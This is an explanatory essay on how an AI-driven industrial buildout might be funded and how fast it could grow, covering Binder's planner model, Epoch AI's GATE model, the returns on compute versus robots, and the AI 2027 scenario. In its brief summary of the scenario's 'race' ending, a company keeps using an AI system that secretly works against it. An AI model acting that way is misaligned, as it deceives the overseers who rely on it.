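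Binder describes the 30% case as conservative and as roughly today's gross savings rate. The second description is doubtful, since he also puts US private investment at 18% of GDP and consumption at about four-fifths of output, which implies a current rate closer to 20%. At that rate, he reports a first doubling in just under six years with no lag, and present-day construction times would add to it. He argues that timelines could stretch much beyond seven years only with very long lags or very low savings rates. But saving a fifth of output and taking two years to build a factory are fairly ordinary in rich countries. A forecast of four to five years therefore assumes that people will invest more and build faster than they do now, which the returns on robots might well persuade them to do.

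At today's GDP of a little over $30 trillion, a 50% savings rate means investing about $15 trillion a year, compared with about $5.5 trillion of private investment now. To invest half its output without cutting consumption, an economy that now consumes four-fifths of its output would first have to produce about 60% more. In Binder's calculation, much of the early increase presumably comes from existing plants working nights and weekends. If they kept their present hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with no lag and no cap on saving, and a half-year lag would make it take longer.

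### Rising consumption and recycled buildings

Holding consumption at today's level simplifies the calculation, but consumption is unlikely to stay flat in a boom. In a separate test, Binder lets it grow at a steady rate after the first year. He needs the one-year delay because several industries now sell everything they can spare to households and can't supply more immediately. Even with fairly rapid consumption growth, utilities output doubles in about 3.2 years, compared with 2.4 years when consumption stays flat.

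The test also shows how much investment the planner's path requires. If consumption never grows, the savings rate passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, which Binder thinks no real economy would tolerate. If consumption grows, the rate stays around 40% or 50% for the first few years, which he calls "high but not crazy". He doesn't try to predict which rate people would choose, because he sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving. An arms race could push the rate very high, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could pull it down.

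Recycling existing capital could also speed up the transition. Binder allows the planner to demolish buildings and equipment and use their components for new projects. If a car factory closes, for example, the planner recovers some fraction of its construction work, machinery and electronics. This shortens the transition by a few months at most, even when Binder sets that fraction unrealistically high, partly because most existing capital is in use making things people need.

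He also lets households postpone buying durable goods and finds that the effect is negligible. This test is less convincing because it relies on durable goods making up less than 2% of consumption. That seems low for a category that includes cars, given that motor vehicles alone are 1.8% of current output in Part 1. If the true share is several times higher, a government that stopped civilian car production could free more capacity than the test suggests.

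### Could chips be the bottleneck?

A reader commenting on Part 1 questioned whether even an enormous increase in spending could double the output of advanced chips every year, and thought chips might soon limit AI companies more than energy or investment does. The reader didn't expect a chip shortage to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but considered the bottleneck important enough to analyze separately.

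Binder was most doubtful of a bottleneck in an economy that already has the right mix of industries. He argued that chips would be a small part of such an economy's capital even at pessimistic costs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by producing more. He was also skeptical of a bottleneck for growth from today's starting point, but he admitted that a shortage within a larger industry could fail to show up in his tables.

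The reader wasn't persuaded and suggested that chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Another commenter asked whether the worry applied to all chips or only to the most advanced. Expanding extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, may be hard, but making more chips of older designs may be much easier. Robots that could run on older chips would avoid much of the problem.

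Binder's answer seems right for the long-run growth rate, because an economy that has been growing steadily can order next year's chip factories in advance. It is weaker for the transition, when nobody has placed those orders yet. A component can be a tiny share of total cost and still delay everything that needs it. The 71-industry tables also don't separate advanced chips from other electronics, so the planner may be able to expand chip production more easily than any real company could. The model also uses the same lag for every industry, although a chip plant probably takes longer to build and start up than a warehouse.

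The outcome depends partly on how much computing a robot needs. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second would match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. When Binder makes both computing and robots ten times as expensive, which covers only part of that range, the day-and-night growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. In the comments, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expected the problem to be brief because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

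### What the planner leaves out

The planner never has to persuade anyone to invest. In the power station example, the best plan spends almost four years equipping machine factories before it delivers anything to the power company. A planner can order that because he knows the power stations will follow. In a market, the owner of each machine factory and the bank must both believe that buyers will still be there when the new building is finished. High prices encourage owners to expand, but an owner who doubts the boom will last can also keep the same factory and collect the higher profits.

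Binder's dates are therefore close to the earliest that present production methods allow, if his data are right. They aren't forecasts of what investors will do. He acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect capital toward rapid growth and that early construction may be slow while builders learn to automate it, but his tables include neither delay. If investors hesitated for 18 months, the figure in the middle of the table would rise from 4.3 to 5.8 years after full automation.

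Lasting caution would delay growth more than a short hesitation. With a half-year lag, an economy that saves 30% instead of 50% reaches its first doubling a year late and its second almost two years late. If investors wait a year and then save 50%, both doublings come one year late.

A market could move faster than the planner in one respect. The planner guarantees every household today's basket of goods, while robot builders in a market could outbid households for copper, vehicles and construction crews. Some people would then consume less, leaving more materials for the buildout. But saving above 70% brings no gain, so the benefit would be limited, and voters might object to the higher prices.

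The model also omits the years before full automation. It starts with the 2017 mix of industries and robots that can do every job, whereas some industries would automate well before others. Binder expects that by the time of full automation the economy will already have shifted toward automation and capital goods, which would shorten the transition. New power stations would help most, because electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. But partly automated factories still need workers, so they can't multiply the way fully automated ones do in the model. Binder leaves these years for later work because any estimate would depend on how quickly companies adopt AI and how much capital they move before full automation, which he considers at least as uncertain as the construction lags.

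## Growth models that calculate how much investment would be worthwhile

Binder's planner takes over an economy in which machines can already do every job. In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the world economy whose planner starts earlier, in 2025, when computers can do about a tenth of all tasks, and must decide how much to spend on automating the rest. The seed equation takes the investment share as given, whereas GATE calculates what share would be worthwhile.

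### From spending to automation and back

*GATE* (2025), the paper that sets out the model, describes a loop in which the planner buys chips and data centres and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. This increases effective compute, the amount of calculation that AI hardware can do, adjusted upward as algorithms improve. Some of this compute is used to train AI systems that can do a wider range of tasks. The rest runs copies of those systems as "digital workers". Output rises, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more compute.

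The model assumes a curve that links the amount of computation used in training to the share of tasks AI can automate. On this curve, full automation takes about 10^36.5 training operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. At the default settings, each of roughly the last six tenfold increases in training computation before full automation automates about 15% of all tasks.

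Output depends on human and digital labor and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Tasks complement each other, so a shortage of workers for one task holds back the others. Partial automation is still valuable. If AI provides unlimited labor for half of all tasks and the displaced workers move into the other half, output roughly triples under the default formula, without any added ordinary capital.

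The planner chooses the path of spending that maximizes the well-being of an average household over time:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, and β is a discount rate of 5% a year. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The planner therefore has two reasons to limit investment, because the gains from AI come later and go to richer people.

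### The price of building quickly

GATE also makes fast expansion expensive. If the planner adds new compute equal to a fraction x of the existing stock within a year, each unit costs its normal price multiplied by

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

The timescale a is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory and start production. The exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. Ordinary capital follows the same formula with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year.

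| Capital added in one year, share of existing stock | Price of compute, multiple of normal | Price of ordinary capital, multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

A planner who adds 100% to the compute stock in a year thus spends nine-tenths of the money on the premium for building quickly. GATE treats this premium as output that is used up, but in a market, part of it would be profit that chip makers could spend again.

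Epoch AI's documentation overstates these costs in one example. Someone spends as much in one year as the whole existing stock is worth, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, and the documentation puts the loss at around 70% of the money. By the formula, about 73% of the money becomes capital and 27% is lost, so the two shares seem to be swapped in the example.

### Where the $25 trillion comes from

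*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. It contrasts this with commitments of about $500 billion, such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. GATE starts from yearly spending of about $300 billion on compute and the related research, so its optimum is roughly 80 times that. The launch post, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gave the optimum as 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called it unrealistic.

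Potlogea and Ho attribute the result mainly to the value of automating labor. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated labor would capture much of that. Suppose an extra $25 trillion of investment brought full automation forward by one year, and that year of automated work was worth $50 trillion. Even if the gain came ten years later, it would be worth about $30 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, which is more than the $25 trillion invested. This simplified calculation leaves out the fact that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but it shows why a planner might spend trillions long before AI produces much.

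The calculation works only if the planner is confident that the gain will come. In the default version, the planner knows that enough compute will eventually automate every task, and how much is needed. The planner also coordinates spending worldwide, so no two laboratories pay to train similar systems, and counts every benefit, whoever receives it. The model assumes that AI systems can replace workers in every task without needing bodies or tools of their own. Epoch AI names this assumption as one source of the unrealistic figure.

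This AI investment would also take nearly all of the world's gross savings, which the GATE paper puts at about 27% of world output. The paper's figures for ordinary capital imply that replacing worn-out buildings and machines costs another $29 trillion a year, also about 27% of output. The planner must therefore cut consumption deeply or let existing capital run down. According to the launch post, the planner shifts substantial resources from ordinary capital to compute.

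### Adding spillovers, doubt and slower construction

Epoch AI built optional features to make the planner more cautious. One represents spillovers, the benefits of research that go to rivals and customers instead of the firm that paid for it. When Potlogea and Ho set this "R&D wedge" to 10, so that the planner treats a dollar of research as if it were ten cents, the planner's investment in 2025 barely changed.

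The wedge is weaker than it sounds, which probably explains much of its small effect. GATE already assumes steeply diminishing returns to research. The pace of improvement rises only with research spending to the power of 0.14, so a tenfold cut in spending slows the expected improvement by just 28%. The wedge also leaves the return on buying chips unchanged, whereas a real firm that expected to collect a tenth of the benefits would apply that fraction to its whole investment, including chips. The small effect is therefore poor evidence that spillovers matter little.

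Doubt about the technology makes more difference. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume that automation was equally likely to stop at 30% of tasks or eventually reach 100%. This doubt and the wedge together cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or some $16 trillion. That is still more than 50 times the starting level, because an even chance of automating all work remains extremely valuable. Many investors presumably consider full automation much less likely than that, at least within the working life of a chip.

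Higher adjustment costs would also reduce the sum. GATE's planner buys compute until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. If the value of compute stayed the same, the formula implies that doubling the timescale from two years to four would halve the first year's spending on compute. That would leave about $12 trillion if the whole $25 trillion went to compute. But scarcer compute would be worth more, so spending would probably fall by less than half.

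### Why firms would fund less

A project can be worthwhile for society and still go unfunded. Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion, has an even chance of success, and would be worth $600 billion to the world if it succeeded. The expected benefit is $300 billion, so GATE's planner would build it. A firm that could collect only a quarter of the benefit, because rivals copied its methods and customers got low prices, would expect $75 billion, less than the project's cost, and turn it down.

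If the firm could collect half, it would expect $150 billion and want to invest, but it might not have the $100 billion it needed. A lender who recovered nothing after a failure would need $200 billion back after a success to break even, and few loans are made on those terms. The firm would need enough cash of its own or shareholders willing to risk the entire sum.

GATE's add-ons cover only parts of this problem. The wedge represents returns from research that leak to others, and the uncertainty setting represents doubt about the technology, but nothing in the model represents borrowing limits. It has no firms, lenders or interest rates, and its planner can use the whole world's output without borrowing.

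Potlogea and Ho suggest further reasons why actual spending differs from the level GATE calculates as optimal. Investors may expect regulators to block adoption or governments to tax away high profits. They may be unsure what it costs to automate physical tasks, or they may follow one another and expect the world to stay as it is. They might also see flaws in the model that its builders missed. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which cause is the main one, but they take the result as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against AI's harms.

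That inference seems weak as long as the reason investors hold back is unknown. Society is missing worthwhile projects if they hold back because others would capture some of the returns. But if the reason is that robots are expensive and GATE leaves out that expense, investors are right to be cautious and its optimum is too high.

### Golub's review and other criticisms

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publication. He especially liked how it treats hardware and software: better algorithms improve every existing chip, while better chip designs help only newly purchased ones. His main reservations were about how GATE models people and AI working together, and about its planner.

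GATE uses one fixed number for how easily tasks can substitute for each other. Golub pointed out that the relationship between tasks changes as AI improves. A system that now handles routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. He thought this could significantly alter the model's predictions. The Epoch AI team concedes in the paper that a single constant is too simple and leaves a richer version for later.

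Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other forces that make private choices differ from the planner's. He noted that, apart from research spillovers, markets would reach the planner's solution if they were sufficiently complete, meaning roughly that people could trade every risk and borrow against any future income. The team replies in the paper that it chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI firms compete, and that it intends to study market versions.

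He also doubted that firms necessarily invest too little in AI research. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, they may overspend to get ahead. They also don't bear the risks their work creates for others, so slower development could be better for society. Potlogea and Ho accept that such harms are a reason against investing more, but GATE leaves them out when it calculates the best level of investment. If the harms are large, $25 trillion is not the best amount for society, even if every other assumption holds.

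Golub found the choice of adjustment costs controversial and wanted the main text to give the reasons for it. The paper's appendix cites construction times for chip factories and British data on ordinary capital, but the exponent of 4 for compute is based mostly on the judgment that chip supply chains are hard to expand. He also disliked the idea that AI lets an economy "accumulate labor", because the economy is accumulating software and machines. The team calls the phrase a metaphor and expects other formulations to give similar predictions.

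The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were harsher in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and both put the chance of that at around one in a thousand. They thought the curve that turns compute into automation was essentially made up. Benzell got 10% growth in 2030 even with the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, and he argued that a useful model should allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

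Benzell objected that five leading laboratories duplicate much of each other's training, so he would divide the training figures by five. He conceded that this might delay automation by only about a year, since training grows so quickly. Fradkin guessed that investment is too low overall because firms don't capture all the returns on it, and that this lowers investment more than racing raises it. An industry can invest too little and still waste part of what it spends on duplication.

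Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. But they respond that even with the wedge, the uncertainty and a rule that displaced workers can never change tasks, the model still has the world economy growing by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. They also note that some AI researchers criticize GATE for being too cautious, since it leaves out AI's effect on general technological progress. However, criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is about right, and the growth results depend on the same automation curve that Benzell and Fradkin reject.

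### Compute, general capital and missing robots

GATE divides physical capital into compute and a single stock of about $450 trillion that includes everything from houses to machine tools. Neither category lists robots separately. A digital worker is an amount of computing power, and such workers can do any task, from writing contracts to laying bricks, once training passes the level required for that task. *GATE* acknowledges that the distinction between cognitive and manual work probably matters a great deal, but reports that the team found no good measurements for modeling robotics. Fradkin objected that full automation, as GATE defines it, would require somebody to build all the robots.

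The $25 trillion therefore includes no money for robot factories, and the 24% share can't be used as the seed investment in Binder's equation. If manual tasks need robots, compute alone can capture less of the $50 trillion wage bill, so the optimal spending on compute before the robots exist should be lower. Total investment could be higher or lower than GATE's figure, depending on what the robots cost and how the planner splits spending between robots and compute.

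GATE's adjustment costs don't capture the difficulty of building robot factories either. The model would treat the factories as ordinary capital, and its adjustment costs depend on how fast the entire $450 trillion capital stock expands. Spending an extra $1 trillion on robot factories in one year would therefore raise the cost of new capital by only about 0.2%. In reality, machinery prices would rise far more, because $1 trillion is several times the yearly output of the US machinery industry, which is about 1% of the country's total in Binder's tables.

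## Dividing capital between computing power and physical automation

GATE's planner can buy chips or ordinary capital, but investors in a real buildout would also have to choose between chips and robots. A company could spend $1 billion on servers that do office work, or on robots and the factories and power supply they need. Investors would delay the robot factories for as long as servers earned more.

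### The equal-returns rule

An investor who wants the highest return keeps buying servers until the next dollar spent on them earns no more than a dollar spent on robots. If both are attracting money, the returns on the last dollar must match:

(v_C − m_C)/p_C − d_C = (v_R − m_R)/p_R − d_R

C stands for computing and R for robots. The variable v is the value of the work that one more unit does in a year, and m is its yearly running cost, mainly electricity and repairs. The price p includes installation and, for a server, a share of the building. The fraction d is how much of its value the unit loses each year because it wears out or newer models are cheaper. The same expression applies to factories, mines and power stations.

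Suppose a $400,000 server does work worth $300,000 a year, costs $60,000 a year to run and loses 30% of its value each year. Its income after running costs is 60% of its price, so it returns 30% a year after depreciation. A $50,000 robot that does work worth $30,000 a year, costs $5,000 to run and loses 20% of its value also returns 30%, so an investor would have no reason to prefer either.

Investors maximize their return by putting each additional dollar where it earns the most, so the split depends on how much they have to invest. In a hypothetical example, the first dollar spent on servers earns 100% a year, and the return falls by 20 percentage points with each further $100 billion. Robots start at 40% and fall by 5 points per $100 billion. Investors with $300 billion would put all of it into servers. With $800 billion, they would put half into each and earn 20% on the last dollar in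 both. Even if nearly all AI investment now goes to computing, a much larger sum might not.

Slow construction makes physical projects less attractive. If servers earn 50% a year and the owner reinvests the earnings, a dollar grows to $2.25 in two years. A dollar that spends those two years in an unfinished power station earns nothing, so the station must then earn 2.25 times as much per dollar invested as servers do to compete. Investors who see robot returns rising would also have to start building before those returns overtake server returns, or their projects would be finished two years late.

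### What the first server and the first robot earn

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

A server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking raises the total to about $425,000. It performs about 30 × 10^15 operations a second, about as many as 30 human brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. Because the server runs continuously and a person works only about 2,000 hours a year, it replaces about 130 workers. Binder estimates that the server pays for itself in about a week, but his inputs imply 17 days. He values a worker's year at $70,000, which makes the work of 130 workers worth $9.1 million a year.

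The six-week payback time for the robot is also too short, because the $30,000 covers only the robot's body. In Binder's setup, a data center controls the robot, and a robot that works nonstop needs a thirtieth of a server, or about $14,000 of computing capital. Including this capital raises the payback time to almost nine weeks.

On these assumptions, a robot can never pay back its cost faster than a server. It needs the same computing per hour of work, plus a body, and Binder gives manual and office work about the same hourly value. If replacing a person took ten times as much computing, the server would pay back its cost in about 24 weeks and the robot in about 34. The robot could pay back faster only if manual work paid better than office work, which might happen once AI had made office work cheap.

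### Why the returns fall

These payback times apply to the first units, which replace workers at today's wages, and the number of workers to replace is limited. Replacing 100 million people's office and control work would take about 770,000 servers, at a cost of about $330 billion, or roughly 1% of US GDP. Any servers added after that would have to do work that nobody is now paid to do.

Competition would lower the returns much sooner. Customers don't pay a worker's wage for computing if another owner offers it for less. According to the appendix to Part 1, such a server brings in about $140,000 a year in rent, at $2.50 per chip-hour and 80% use. That is less than a sixtieth of the $9.1 million in wages. At that rent, the owner needs three years to recover $425,000, or about five and a half years if the services and supplies that take up some 45% of revenue are deducted. The rent is low partly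 because current AI systems can't replace 130 people per server. But even if future systems could, competing owners would pass most of the savings on to customers.

Equipment prices would rise at the same time. Under GATE's formula, buyers who double the stock of computing in one year pay ten times the normal price, which would lengthen a 17-day payback to nearly six months.

A further problem with robots is that only the first ones can take over existing workstations, including at night when nobody is using them. Later robots need new workstations. If a new workstation, with its tools, floor space and power connection, costs $500,000 and earns a normal 10% a year by itself, the robot and workstation together cost $530,000 and earn $310,000 a year, giving a payback time of about 1.7 years.

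Investment would probably go first to servers for office work, then to robots in existing plants, and then to new plants and power stations. These stages would overlap because returns differ between industries and construction takes time.

### Why computing may absorb the money first

Computing already has buyers. Binder notes that AI is typically far cheaper than people at the tasks it can do, such as transcription, routine translation and writing short computer programs. A company that buys servers can sell these services now, through existing supply chains. Humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because makers produce few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. At $200,000, even a robot that could do everything a worker does would take about 40 weeks to earn back the price of its body, and current models lack the dexterity and intelligence to do that much.

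Price trends favor computing as well. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months and the price of computing about every two years. The price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving every 13 years. The robot prices for the last few years must be projections, because their source dates from 2021. Kording and Marinescu conclude that companies will have much more reason to replace labor with AI than with robots.

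But falling prices also hurt owners. If an equally good server costs half as much two years from now, today's server loses about 29% of its value each year, even if it doesn't wear out. A buyer who recovers the cost in 17 days can ignore this loss, but if recovering the cost takes five and a half years, rents would probably fall long before then.

Heavy investment in computing would delay a buildout to the extent that it takes money or materials that robot factories would have used. The amount of money diverted can differ from the amount of materials. In Binder's data, semiconductors make up about 49% of an AI data center's capital, electrical equipment 10%, construction 7% and machinery 7%. If investors moved $1 trillion from robot plants to data centers, only about $240 billion of it would go to electrical equipment, construction and machinery, the goods that a buildout needs most. When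 investors later returned to physical projects, most of those suppliers' capacity would still be available, though chip makers might be short of capacity.

The total amount of money available for computing and physical automation isn't fixed. High returns on computing may attract savings that would otherwise have paid for housing or government debt, and some of the new data-center power supply could later serve factories. Conversely, Forethought expects industrial growth to rapidly increase the supply of energy and computing. An AI company with enough cash might build power stations to run more chips, and even robots to build more power stations.

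### When more intelligence stops helping

Kording gave Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania publication, the example of someone restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand takes a minimum amount of time. He and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. When the amount of physical equipment and labor is fixed, extra intelligence adds less and less.

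Their model divides the economy into physical production, P, and intelligence, I. Physical production uses machines and labor, while intelligence uses AI and labor and covers everything that people can do remotely. The two combine to produce total output:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, which sets how much physical production matters, is 0.2 in the baseline. The exponent ρ sets how easily intelligence and physical production can replace each other. Its baseline value of −0.67 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so if intelligence becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical production, firms use only about 6% more of it for each unit of physical production.

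When ρ is negative, output has a ceiling. As I grows without limit, the intelligence term approaches zero, and Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. With the baseline values and every intelligence task automated, the ceiling is about 3.2 times the output at the starting amount of AI. The table shows how the gains change as I increases.

| AI capital, multiple of baseline | Extra output from doubling AI capital | Extra output from doubling physical capital |
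|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 19% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 8 | 14% | 36% |
| 32 | 7% | 43% |

More AI makes each machine more valuable, so the gain from doubling physical capital rises as the gain from doubling AI falls. But doubling all physical capital would cost far more than doubling AI capital, so these percentages don't measure returns per dollar. If the baseline AI capital were worth $1 trillion and the physical capital $30 trillion, a dollar of physical capital would start to earn more than a dollar of AI capital only after AI capital had grown between eightfold and sixteenfold. Cheaper chips would postpone that point. The model is therefore consistent with a long period of investment in computing followed by a shift to physical capital.

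Kording and Marinescu set the amount of physical capital by hand in their simulations and mainly study wages, so they don't calculate a shift in investment toward it. They remark, though, that this investment would probably rise if the model allowed a choice. Saturation is therefore a reason to expect more spending on robots rather than to doubt that a buildout could happen.

How soon saturation sets in depends on ρ, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu take it from estimates of how US manufacturers substitute between capital and labor, and also try values from −1 to −0.1. With τ at 0.2, the ceiling is five times physical production at ρ = −1 and nearly ten million times at ρ = −0.1, which is so high that it would never affect an investor. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling, and companies can keep replacing physical goods with virtual ones.

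The direct evidence cited for saturation is suggestive at best. One study found that Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and another found that US users saved 5.4% in late 2024. Saturation could explain such small savings, but so could chatbots that weren't very capable or workers who were still learning to use them.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as requiring many tasks, each of which can be done by either capital or labor. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so a shortage of some tasks limits total output even if output of the others is unlimited. For example, if all tasks are equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited output in half of them would only double total output if nothing changed in the other half. Unlimited output in nine-tenths of them would raise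 it tenfold.

If AI did all the office work and people still did all the manual work, the manual tasks would limit output, and machines that could do them would be very valuable. Workers who moved from offices to factories would partly ease the shortage of manual labor and make those machines less valuable, at least for a while.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in US history. Better machines raised productivity mainly because firms kept extending them to more tasks. Machine productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity and general improvements combined. But if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of capital and labor) through 2023, even with the same improvement in machines.

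In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but very slowly at first. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. The results over those 75 years are nearly the same whether people keep a small set of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti mark the January 2026 draft as very preliminary and warn that the numbers will change. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms had automated tasks in the past, and they consider these estimates the weakest part of their results.

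The slow start is hard to reconcile with Binder's six-week payback, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about when machines replace workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. If a worker earns $150 a day and makes 30 parts, and a machine rents for $100 a day and makes 20, each part costs $5 either way. The switch saves nothing at first, and the gains come later as the machine improves. Binder instead assumes that AI capable of any job arrives while wages are still high, so the first robot takes over work worth nearly nine times its price each year.

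If robots improve gradually, their early returns would be modest, and most investment could go to computing for a long time. Investors would have reason to shift money into robots quickly if capable AI suddenly made existing robot bodies useful. Jones and Tonetti's history can't show which is more likely, because none of the machines in it could do every task.

### Most of the capital is neither chips nor robots

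The choice between chips and robots affects only a small part of the investment in a buildout. By Binder's figures, the control and office computing for 100 million workers costs about $330 billion. If half of them did manual work, replacing that half would take about 11 million robot bodies, costing about $340 billion. The two costs together equal about 2% of the $34 trillion of plant, equipment and public infrastructure in his US data. Doubling production would also require roughly doubling that other capital.

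Robots and data centers make up less than 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy modeled. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that making robots is much less of a constraint than producing energy and raw materials. Once investors had bought the first robots, they would follow the equal-returns rule and put most of their remaining money into machine tools, metal plants, buildings and power stations. A forecast that counts only spending on robot companies would therefore leave out most of the cost of a buildout.

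Binder's 2026 model divides capital among computing, robots and everything else, but it fixes how much computing and robot capital automation requires. Replacing each dollar of physical labor takes 10 cents of robot bodies and 5 cents of data-center capital. An extra server adds nothing unless it can be used to control a robot or do office work, which is a more extreme form of saturation than Kording and Marinescu's. *GATE* gives its planner more choice, and users can add a fixed resource such as land, which would become another bottleneck. But it doesn't model robots separately, so the planner can't choose between investing in robots and chips.

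The fixed recipe probably understates the demand for computing. Binder assumes that the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already finished, and that data centers only do the work people do now. Real companies would also buy chips to train better systems and to run research that no human team could afford. Their spending would depend on how much they expected this research to earn, and neither payback time includes those earnings.

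## What scenario writers and forecasters assume about funding

Scenario writers describe the buildout as a series of events, so they have to decide who buys the first robot factories and when, but they rarely state a price. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional AI company called OpenBrain as its systems overtake people at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that secretly works against it. In the "slowdown" ending, it returns to a more transparent design before continuing. Both endings include a rush to build robots in 2028.

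Two of the scenario's authors, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, defended this timetable on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a later milestone, the point at which AI systems could keep running and expanding even if every human died.

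| Text | Sum or share | Source of the money | Start | What it buys | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the endings | $400 billion a year | Mostly large technology companies | 2025 | Data centers | Faster AI research |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Under 1% of a company worth $10 trillion; no sum for converting the plants | OpenBrain's shares, with government backing | February 2028 | Car factories | A projected million robots of all kinds a month by mid-2028 |
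| *AI 2027*, race ending | "Trillions", no exact sum | Wall Street | 2028 | New factories and laboratories | A million robots a month by the end of 2028; doubling in a year or less |
| Alexander | No sum | An AI company's high valuation | When superintelligent AI wants robots | Car factories | A million robots a month about a year later |
| Cotra | No sum | Profits from making more chips | The next few years | Chip plants and their automation | Self-sufficient AI, more likely than not within 10 years |
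| Lee | No sum | Profits from robots | After a working prototype, no year | Humanoid robots | 100 million to a billion robots after 10 to 20 years |

The 2028 dates depend on when the AI arrives. *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, but the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. A note added in July 2025 moved the median date for a superhuman AI programmer a year and a half later. On the podcast, Alexander gave only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario. A later arrival would presumably delay the factory purchases too, because OpenBrain relies on the AI to design the robots and manage the plants.

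### Computing first, then factories

Nearly all the investment described in *AI 2027* goes into computing until the end of 2027. For 2026, the scenario gives AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion worldwide and $200 billion for OpenBrain. The labels beneath these figures define both as the cost of owning the computing in use, so the figures seem to measure equipment built up over several years rather than one year's purchases.

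In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so it has no spare revenue for factories and needs investors to cover even its ordinary costs. The revenue figure is believable, given that Anthropic alone earned $17 billion in the September quarter of 2026. The 2027 figure is more contentious. *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a forum critique, objects that the forecast has OpenAI's revenue reaching $140 billion that year, although OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029.

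Revenue matters in both endings because investors use it to judge what OpenBrain is worth, not because it pays for the robot factories directly. A valuation of $10 trillion in early 2028 would be about 70 times the disputed $140 billion in revenue. Anthropic's closing share price on its first day of trading valued it at about 26 times its revenue run rate for the September quarter. OpenBrain's investors would have to expect much faster growth than Anthropic's did, which may be reasonable if the company has just built an AI that can do nearly any cognitive task.

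The government also has a role before 2028, again in computing. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to take rival companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing from 20% to 50% without adding any chips to the world's supply. A note to the slowdown ending in *AI 2027* adds that the rivals' leaders accept token payments in return for places in the merged company.

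In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in a physical buildup in special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives red tape. *AI 2027* does not specify how many trillions or over what period. An investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, and $3 trillion a year would be about 10%.

A self-contained robot economy would double in about a year, according to the race ending. With that doubling time, Binder's equation puts the first doubling of total output about four and a half years after investment begins if the seed is 10% of GDP, and about six years after if it is 3%. In the race ending, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, less than two years after the zones open.

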